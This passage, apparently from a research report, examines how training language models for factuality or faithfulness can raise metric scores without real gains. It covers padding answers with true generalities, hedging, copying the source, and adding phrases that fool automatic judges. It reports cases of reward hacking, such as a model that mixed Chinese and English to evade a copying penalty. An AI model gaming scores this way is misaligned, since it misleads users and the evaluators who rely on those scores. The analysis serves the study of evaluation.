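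All four changes raise factual precision, and the shortened biography scores highest. On F1@20, the padded biography scores highest, slightly ahead of the corrected one, although the padding removed no fabrications. Only the shortened biography passes under the all-or-nothing verdict, so a model gets no credit for correcting four of six errors.

Whether the padded or the corrected biography scores higher depends on K. With K at 19, the corrected one scores higher, at 0.923 to 0.919. Amatya and colleagues used a K of 19 for one set of prompts and 20 for another, where the padded one would score higher. A much higher K gives padding a far larger advantage. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training for factuality, reports F1@100 and asks models for as many details and examples as possible. With K at 100, the original biography scores 0.23, the corrected one 0.30 and the padded one 0.49.

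SAFE's relevance check should block this kind of padding. If it removed all 20 generalities, S would return to 14 and F1@20 to 0.70. But the check also removes relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, it removed the construction date of a Sicilian castle from an answer about what castles used to look like inside.

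Song and colleagues left the relevance check out of VeriScore, partly for this reason, and said they had never seen a model stray as far off topic as the check was meant to catch. That may be true of ordinary models but not of models trained to raise such scores. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every factuality-tuned model that wrote long answers.

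### What length does by itself

As with summaries, longer answers are more likely to fail a test that allows no errors. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, 82% of 10-claim answers are free of errors, but only 55% of 30-claim answers are. Splitting every 30-claim answer into three 10-claim answers would raise the pass rate from 55% to 82% without changing the text.

The assumption of independence is only roughly right. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* examined biographies written by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect on later ones. This measures dependence within a biography, but risk can also vary between biographies because some people are harder to write about. If half the subjects carried no risk of error and the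 other half a 4% risk per claim, the average would still be 2%, but about 83% of the 10-claim answers and 65% of the 30-claim answers would be error-free. Length would therefore matter less than if every claim carried a 2% risk, but it would still matter considerably.

Longer answers also contain a larger share of errors. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies, its factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims is proportional to length, the longest biographies have nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as the shortest, but less than five times as many supported ones.

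The researchers tested three explanations for the fall. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They put errors into the opening sentence and let the model continue, but the precision of the rest was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. The second was that the model gets worse as the text before it grows. They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career and varied the length of the section before it, but the precision of the career section stayed at about 92.5%.

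The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 400 words on a single topic, such as the person's early life, or for 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two. This suggests that GPT-4o starts with its more reliable knowledge and adds doubtful details when it has to write more. If so, a model that learns to stop earlier leaves out its least reliable claims, even if its knowledge hasn't improved.

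### Harmless edits that raise scores

With real judges, a score can rise even when an edit adds no information. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic judges of summaries, including SummaC and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. It used summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A language model also edited the faulty summaries in ways that should not change the facts, such as paraphrasing them, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

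A good judge should score the corrected summaries higher and barely change its score for the other edits. But with four of the six judges, adding the irrelevant sentence often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. This is the summary version of padding, since the added sentence is faithful and the error is still there.

Ramprasad and Wallace then built the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the scores from the same four judges by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. So did adding a sentence that declares the summary consistent with the document. In one example, picked because the effect was large, adding such a sentence after a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date raised the claim's score from 0.33 to 0.76 on a judge called AlignScore. With a cut-off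 of 0.5, like the one on Vectara's leaderboard, the claim would then pass instead of failing. Vectara's own judge, HHEM, wasn't among the six, so it may or may not have this weakness.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen any wording that happens to raise the reward, even if people wouldn't normally end a summary that way, as with "the document discusses". The scores GPT-4o-mini gave hardly changed when such phrases were added, which makes it a safer choice in this respect. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it source documents altered to contain false statements, it rated a true but unsupported summary above the faithful one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents.

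Methods that count claims have a similar problem. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write biographies that are full of trivial facts or that repeat a safe fact in different words. In an example of repetition that they got from ChatGPT, the footballer Adil Rami is a professional player, is part of a squad, and plays in a league. The table gives the factual precision of the two trained models' biographies with and without Core, the filter proposed in the paper.

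| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored far higher on FActScore than Mistral's normal ones. SAFE's relevance check, which Jiang and colleagues apparently left in place, didn't prevent this, since a trivial statement about the right person is still relevant. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can help.

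In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies, then added sentences from the trained models. With enough of this filler, the falsified biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals. A score can therefore rise while the number of fabrications stays the same or increases.

Core filters the extracted claims before they are checked. It drops claims that follow from other claims, and favors claims that are surprising given statements true of nearly everyone in the set, such as that the person exists. With Core, the falsified biographies never outscored the originals. In the Ellingsen example, it should drop a claim that she worked with plants, because that follows from her being a botanist. To drop a statement about Bergen, it would need a separate relevance test, which Core can include. Core can't affect the four hedged claims,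 because the extractor never passes them on. It also depends on entailment models, which make mistakes.

### Telling the changes apart

The simplest check is to report the number of unsupported claims per answer (U) and supported claims per answer (S) separately. U stays at 6 in the padded biography, which shows that the padding didn't reduce the number of unsupported claims, while S drops to 5 in the shortened one because the cut removed supported claims. But U also falls when a model writes less or chooses claims that are easier to confirm, and it excludes any fabrication that the extractor skips. S gives trivial and important facts equal weight. Even together, the two counts can't distinguish the hedged biography from one in which the model deleted four false claims, because both have 14 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones.

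Recall against a list of reference facts is a better measure of detail, since general statements about Norway wouldn't be on the list for Ellingsen. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) draws up the list from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. Both ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1 and combined into a weight. If they count equally, a fact rated 5 and 5 has a weight of 1, while one rated 3 and 2 has a weight of 0.375. Leaving out Ellingsen's flora of Svalbard would then lower recall much more than leaving out the title of a minor paper.

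Their unweighted results show that making more claims can add little coverage of the reference facts. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 and covered 42.6%.

Recall doesn't measure fabrication. The original and padded biographies would have about the same recall, and so would a version with ten more false claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also points out that a list of separate facts can't represent the order and grouping of an answer's content. A biography could cover every fact on the list and put the events in a confusing order.

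A benchmark can combine recall with a check for errors. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each answer. A response passes only if it covers those facts and contains no contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.8%. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often, so its final score was slightly higher (46.9% compared with 44.1%), though the gap was within the margin of error. Under this rule, the shortened biography of Ellingsen would fail if it left out too many of the essential facts.

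Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to the original model's. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use it to check that training for factuality hasn't made answers less helpful, since it can reveal answers that have become too short, vague or irrelevant. It is poor at detecting fabrications, because a language model comparing two biographies may miss an invented medal. Language models also tend to prefer longer answers when they act as judges, so the padded biography could win. A good win rate is weaker evidence of helpfulness when win rate is part of the training reward, as in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' work, because the model may have learned to produce answers that judge prefers.

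Comparing answers of equal length removes the advantage of writing less. GPT-4o gained four points of precision when the prompt asked for 100 words instead of 500. If training shortens a model's biographies by that much and raises precision by four points, the original model with a word limit might do just as well. A fair test would prompt the original and trained models for answers of several lengths and compare their precision at each length. This test can't detect changes that don't affect length, such as replacing a date that might be wrong with a vaguer statement. It may also force a model that has learned to stop at the limit of its knowledge to write past it.

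The most informative check is to trace each claim from the original answer to the new one and record whether the model corrected, deleted, kept or blurred it, meaning that it hedged the claim or made it less specific. The table shows this for the six false claims about Ellingsen, and adds a fifth version in which the model replaces four of them with four unrelated true claims.

| Version | Corrected | Deleted | Blurred | Kept |
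|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four false claims corrected | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut to five safe claims | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 true generalities added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Four false claims hedged | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Four false claims replaced | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first and last versions both have 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, so every score based on those counts is the same, but only the first gives Ellingsen's correct year of birth. The supported claims need tracing too, because the shortened biography also loses nine true claims.

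Tracing misses new fabrications because they have no counterpart in the original answer, so someone has to count them separately. A claim can also disappear by chance, because a model writes a somewhat different biography each time. Researchers would also have to trace claims between two answers from the untrained model to see how many disappear without training. The corrected summaries that Ramprasad and Wallace used come close to a traced comparison, but people made those corrections, so they only test the judges.

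Finally, researchers can score the answers with a judge that wasn't used in training. This can reveal whether the model has learned to exploit one judge's flaws, but not whether it exploits a flaw that both judges share. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own fast version of VeriScore and used the original for the final evaluation. They call this partial evidence against overfitting to one judge, but the two versions follow the same procedure, so a true but irrelevant claim can raise the score in both.

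### When deleting an error is enough

Deleting a fabrication leaves readers of the biography with one fewer false statement to believe, regardless of what the model has learned. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that removing false statements also makes an answer shorter. If researchers treated every shorter answer as an attempt to game the score, they would penalise models for leaving out errors.

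The strength of this argument depends on what else the reader loses. Suppose a false claim does c times as much harm as a true claim does good. An answer is then worth S − cU, where false claims count even if they are hedged and generalities add nothing. The original biography is worth 14 − 6c and the shortened one 5, so the shortened one is better if c is above 1.5. The corrected biography is worth 18 − 2c, so the shortened one is better than that only if c is above 6.5. Someone looking up drug doses may well put c that high, but someone reading about a botanist out of curiosity probably wouldn't. The padded biography is never worth more than the original.

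A model may also learn to leave a false claim out of long answers but still make it when asked directly. For example, it may omit the Linnean Medal from Ellingsen's biography but say she won it when a user asks about her awards. Researchers could test for this by asking the tuned model directly about each claim it deleted.

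## What happens when a model is trained to stay faithful to its source?

A model can score well on faithfulness by copying its source. A document nearly always supports its own sentences, so an entailment classifier can easily judge a sentence copied from it word for word. According to *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries, factual errors become more frequent as a summary's sentences move further from the source's wording. Training that rewards faithfulness may therefore teach a model to copy more without making it any better at rephrasing.

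Copying reduces fabrication, and someone who asks what a contract says may prefer its exact words. But a good summary often has to combine facts from several parts of a document, which copied sentences can't do briefly. A gain from copying also doesn't show how well the model will do when it has to rephrase.

### How researchers measure copying

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures, coverage and density. Software reads the summary from left to right and, at each point, finds the longest run of words that also appears in the article. Each run is a fragment, which can be a single word. If a summary has n words and its fragments have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then:

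- coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …)/n
- density = (f₁² + f₂² + …)/n

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting words outside any fragment as zero. Suppose the source is "Ellingsen published a flora of Svalbard in 1938 after ten summers on the islands."

| Summary | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
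|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen published a flora of Svalbard in 1938. | 8 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Ellingsen published a flora of the islands after 1938. | 5, 2, 1, 1 | 100% | 3.4 |
| Her book about Arctic plants took a decade of fieldwork. | 1, 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

The summary with "after 1938" is false, although every word in it comes from the source, so coverage isn't enough by itself. The summary about fieldwork is a fair paraphrase, but to accept it, a judge has to recognise that a flora is a book about plants, that Svalbard is in the Arctic, and that ten summers there amount to a decade of fieldwork.

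High density doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. If the source contains the sentence "Colleagues wrongly believed she had won the Linnean Medal", a model could copy only the last six words and state something false. Copying whole sentences is much safer.

### Gains no better than copying

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether methods for improving faithfulness did better than copying alone. They used BART, an older language model, and mainly two datasets, one of which pairs the first sentences of news articles with their headlines. They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human-written headline, split them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each. These four models had no special training for faithfulness, so they show how faithful a model becomes just by copying more.

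Three annotators then judged each of 200 headlines per model, and a model's score is the share of judgments that were "faithful". The table's last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest quarter models.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
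| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Ordinary model, all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, and DAE trains only on the words that a checker marks as supported. Both methods scored three to four points higher than the ordinary model, but no higher than expected for a model that copies as much from its source. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

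The results on the headline dataset support a weaker conclusion. Going from 76% to 80% coverage raises the expected score by only about 0.6 points, while Loss Truncation gained 3.8. The ordinary model started well below the expected score, and both methods mostly closed that gap. A developer could have done as well by training on headlines that copy more, but that doesn't mean copying caused the gain. The margin of error on each score is also at least three points. On the other dataset, of how-to articles, DAE did beat the expected score.

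The selector, the team's own method, uses a trained checker to screen headlines from the four quarter models, then picks the accepted headline that copies least. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary model and copied much less, so a system can apparently copy less without becoming less faithful.

### An entailment classifier as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained Google's T5 model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on the BBC's own summaries, which often contain details missing from the article. They then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each summary:

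reward = (1 − α) × log(E) + α × log(P₀/P)

E is the probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article entails the summary. P₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model would have written this summary before reinforcement learning, and P is the probability that it would now. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose α is 0.1. A summary with an E of 0.9 that the model is now ten times as likely to write gets 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or −0.33. A summary with an E of 0.1 whose probability hasn't changed gets −2.07. The penalty would cancel the faithful summary's advantage only if the model had become about 400 million times as likely to write it. For a 20-word summary, each word would need to become only about 2.7 times as likely on average.

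The table gives the results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per version and had to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The two trained versions also differed in how randomly they picked words. Roit and colleagues used a measure similar to the density defined above.

| | Before | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
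| Ratings of "faithful" | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Ratings of "salient" (has the important content) | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With the lighter penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier rejected fell by 85%, while the share of "unfaithful" ratings fell by only 40%. The summaries improved, but the classifier missed much of the remaining problem. Most raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from this version, and 28 of those contained small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the reward didn't discourage them.

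The summaries became 18% shorter, which accounts for some of the gain. If every word had the same independent risk of error, shortening alone would have raised the share of "faithful" ratings from 27% to about 35%, well short of the actual 57%. Shortening could account for more of the gain if the model first cut the words most likely to be wrong.

Copying seems to explain little of the change in faithfulness. The published averages imply that, after training, a typical summary had fewer words found in the article (about 13.3, down from 15.0) and fewer new words (about 4.4, down from 6.7). Coverage, the share of a summary's words found in the article, rose because the model dropped proportionally more of the new words. Density stayed low.

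Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which training with the heavier penalty changed the classifier's label for a summary, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which the police had arrested two people. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". It had changed the main claim in 16 cases and swapped one person or thing for another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way. Omitted or vaguer details were therefore more common than changes that could have been corrections. Readers don't seem to have missed the lost details, since the ratings for important content went up.

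A much smaller T5, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the BBC's. The larger models, trained with the same settings, changed the length of their summaries only slightly. For Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 94.1% of summaries before reinforcement learning and 99.4% after. Length fell by only 4%, probably because the model had fewer unsupported details to remove.

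### Training on short answers to improve long ones

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANOE, a method that uses 10,000 synthetic questions, each with a passage and a known short answer. It does not use a faithfulness judge as the reward. Some passages contradict common knowledge, so the model has to follow the passage instead of its memory.

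The model writes a long answer and then a short one, and earns up to three points. It gets one point if the short answer is correct and one for following the required format. For the third, it answers the question again with its long answer in place of the passage, and gets the point if its short answer is still correct.

This third reward checks only whether the long answer preserves the fact in question. If the question is where Super Mario comes from, one of the paper's examples, a long answer could name Japan, add an invented date, and still earn all three points.

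Even so, faithfulness improved on all three long-answer tasks. The faithfulness scores below are the percentage of responses in which an automatic checker called MiniCheck found no unsupported statement. MiniCheck wasn't part of the reward, so the models can't have learned to exploit it directly. The table also shows GPT-4o's quality ratings, averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | News summaries | Simplified text | Questions about passages | Quality |
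|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 74.4 | 77.1 → 84.4 | 58.5 → 64.9 | 64.3 → 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.4 → 72.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 | 61.2 → 65.2 | 74.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.2 → 75.7 | 82.3 → 91.1 | 63.4 → 68.4 | 79.1 → 85.0 |

Si and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the short questions, without the reward for long answers. It got better at the short questions but began answering every kind of request by copying fragments from the passage. Its quality score was 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained Llama model. They left out its faithfulness score because the copying had made MiniCheck's verdicts meaningless.

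The quality ratings suggest that the full method doesn't produce such fragments, but a model that copied whole sentences could still get a good rating. The main results don't include answer length or a measure of copying. Length could matter a great deal under this all-or-nothing test. If each statement had the same independent chance of failing, making a third fewer statements would alone raise the Llama model's score on summaries from 64.2% to 74.4%.

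Training may also have made the model refuse less often. In one published example, the original Qwen 7B replied that the passages didn't mention what Greeks say when they break plates, while the trained model found the answer, "Opa!", in a description of a television episode. But this is a single example chosen to show the method's strengths, so we can't tell from it whether refusals became rarer overall.

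Other recent work varies what the reward measures. When *GRACE* (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct answers, the model's accuracy rose but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) bases rewards on the probability of a "yes" to questions such as whether the context supports the answer. A sentence copied from the context would presumably score well on that question.

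### How Ant Group reached the top of Vectara's leaderboard

*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) describes how Ant Group trained INS-S1-32B. This is probably Finix-S1-32B, which led both of Vectara's datasets, or a closely related model. The paper doesn't mention Finix, but the company, size and 0.6% hallucination rate all match. AntTech's *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models* also credits Ant's insurance team with first place on the leaderboard.

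The team started from Qwen3-32B and based part of the reward on HHEM, Vectara's own judge. The model kept finding ways to raise the reward that the team didn't want, so they added a penalty each time:

| Reward | What the model began to do |
|---|---|
| HHEM score | copy the prompt word for word |
| with a penalty for copied word sequences | mix Chinese and English, which got around the check for copying |
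| with a penalty for mixing languages | repeat the same structures |
| with a penalty for repetition | no further problem reported |

The model learned to copy its source without being told to, because HHEM's scores rewarded copying, as Ladhak and colleagues' results would suggest. When the team penalised copying, the model learned to avoid the penalty instead of simply rephrasing.

With the final reward, the hallucination rate on HHEM's test fell from 2.8% to 0.6%. If the team used the leaderboard's 831 documents, the number of flagged summaries fell from about 23 to 5. But the team used HHEM both to reward the model and to measure the result. Their training data also included the CNN and Daily Mail collection, the source of most of the leaderboard's original articles. So the drop shows that training improved the score it targeted, but it is weak evidence that the model fabricates less by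 other standards.

Finix's later result is somewhat stronger evidence, because the articles in Vectara's new set are private and the model can't have relied on familiar news stories. However, the judge was still a version of HHEM. Measuring the gain from training would also require Qwen3-32B's rate on the same articles.

If INS-S1-32B is Finix, shorter summaries can't explain the gain. On the old set, Finix's summaries were slightly longer than average, and it almost never refused. If the risk of hallucination per word were constant, Qwen3-32B's summaries would have to be nearly five times as long as Finix's for length alone to explain the fall from 2.8% to 0.6%. Copying from the source is harder to rule out because, although the final reward penalises it, Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the model copied before or after training.

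They do report length for a larger model, INS-S1-235B, in a blind comparison on real insurance questions. Its factuality rate was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for a Qwen model that had also been fine-tuned on the company's business data, and average answer length was almost the same (262 compared with 258). This is stronger evidence that Ant's training helped in practice than the HHEM result is. However, the larger model had also learned a lot about insurance, so the gain may have come from that knowledge instead of closer attention to the source.

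### What the missing figures leave open

Of these groups, only Roit and colleagues report length, copying and human ratings of faithfulness for the same summaries before and after training. We therefore cannot tell how much of CANOE's gain comes from answers that are shorter or copy more from the source, or how much of Ant Group's comes from copying that the penalty missed. Neither Si and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues include FACTS Grounding or RAGTruth in their main results.

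Coverage and density can be calculated from the summaries and their sources, and Vectara published both for its old set. Anyone could use them to measure how much Finix copied and compare it with models that had similar hallucination rates. Finding out whether Ant's training changed the amount of copying would also require summaries of the same articles from Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public.

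## What happens when a model is trained on long-form factuality scores?

A model that summarises a document can raise its faithfulness score by copying, but one that writes from memory has nothing to copy, so training has to change which claims it makes or how it words them. The model may learn to recall facts more reliably, leave out doubtful claims, or replace them with safer ones. Counting the supported and unsupported claims in each answer (S and U) helps to tell these changes apart.

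### Ranking a model's own answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to the same prompt and scored each one with FActScore, so nobody had to write or rank answers by hand. They then used DPO, a preference-tuning method, to make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on accurate answers written by people can increase hallucination when the answers contain facts that are new to the model. This is probably because the model learns to state specific details whether or not it can recall them. Answers sampled from the model itself are less likely to cause this problem. *FactAlign*, also from 2024, uses a label on each sentence to show which ones are wrong, since a ranking of two long answers doesn't identify them.

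Later papers used DPO as a baseline, with mixed results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs ranked by FActScore. Its FActScore rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, but its precision and recall on LongFact each rose by only about half a point. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, ranked Qwen3-8B's answers by their share of correct claims. Precision on biographies rose from 23.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of the claims were still unsupported.

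DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of answers that it wrote beforehand. As the model changes, those answers become less typical of what it would write, and its new mistakes go uncorrected. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training, but it needs a reward that is fast to compute and hard to exploit.

### A reward with three parts

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, describes such a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with similar models that don't write out their reasoning. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged which answers were better.

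| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models had much lower precision than their counterparts. QwQ-32B gave more correct detail than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 gave less. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, so a high win rate can go with more fabrication. The team suspects that the models' developers trained them mainly on mathematics and programming, with little attention to factuality.

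The reward for an answer is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims (S), and T is the total number of claims (S + U). A fast version of VeriScore counts both. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

F/(T + 1) is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims, and it lowers the scores of very short answers the most. An answer with a single supported claim gets 1/2, while one with 50 supported claims and no errors gets 50/51. The logarithm gives diminishing returns for detail, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about as much as going from 20 to 39.

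The five versions of the invented biography of Marta Ellingsen show what the first two terms favour. The table leaves out W and uses the natural logarithm.

| Version | S | U | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Four false claims corrected | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Cut to five safe claims | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 20 true generalities added | 34 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
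| Four false claims hedged | 14 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.09 |

The corrected biography scores highest when λ is 0 or 0.01, but the padded one scores higher when λ is 0.1. If μ were also 0.1, the result would depend on W. If the judge preferred the corrected biography to the reference answer but not the padded one, the bonus of 0.1 would make the corrected one score higher again.

### How the training works

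Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, in two stages. A larger Llama model wrote the 7,000 training questions, such as how barriers keep salt water out of coastal aquifers.

In the first stage, the model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, reasoning before each answer. The team then fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest precision, which taught it the format and gave it examples of reasoning about facts.

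The second stage used the other 4,000 questions and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. The scoring program calculates a reward for each answer.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the four from each reward.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

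If the rewards are 0.80, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, subtracting their average of 0.65 gives +0.15, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. An answer therefore only has to score above the average of the model's answers to the same question to get a positive result. The algorithm also limits how much a single step can change the probabilities and penalizes drift from the starting model.

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. The team ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. For W, the original Llama model wrote its own answer to the question and then judged which of the two was better.

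For comparison, the team also trained a version with DPO in the second stage. For each question, they sampled ten answers and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the difference was more than 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The length limit was meant to keep the model from learning to write less.

### What each part of the reward does

The table gives averages over the six benchmarks: LongFact, the FActScore biographies, the hardest parts of FactBench and FACTORY, and two sets of general questions called FAVA and AlpacaFact. The win rate is against the original model, again judged by GPT-4o. A dash means the paper doesn't report U for that version.

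| Training | Factual precision | S | U | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
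| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained on precision and preference, with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1. Because λ weights the formula's detail term, that term contributed nothing to the main result.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can lead to much shorter, less detailed answers. In this table, however, the model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the original model. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped a little. But GPT-4o picked the trained model's answers in only 43.5% of comparisons, and the researchers found that some of the facts had little to do with the question.

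Adding a reward for detail made this worse. Precision reached 74.5%, the highest in the table, and S rose to 38.3, so the model would look best on claim counts alone, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. The team looked at the answers and found that correct but less relevant general statements had inflated both precision and S.

In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and instead gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. It didn't mention that Wildes is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The answer still scored high on both precision and detail.

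The preference term largely prevented this. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 11 points. A large weight on detail brought the problem back. With λ at 0.1, S was 88% higher than in the original model, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

The DPO version had almost the same precision as the main model but a win rate of only 37.8%. Matching the lengths of the two answers in each DPO pair may have taught the model to prefer safer, more general claims, because making such claims is one way for an answer to have higher precision than another of the same length.

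### Fewer claims, but more supported ones

The main model must have added supported claims or corrected false ones, because shortening alone can't explain its gain. Its answers contain 13% fewer claims than the original model's (39.8 compared with 45.6), but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 while unsupported claims fell by half. Dropping 13% of the claims at random would have left about 20.5 supported and 19.3 unsupported ones, and deleting only unsupported claims would have left the number of supported claims at 23.5.

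The increase in detail was very uneven across the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Factual precision | S | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
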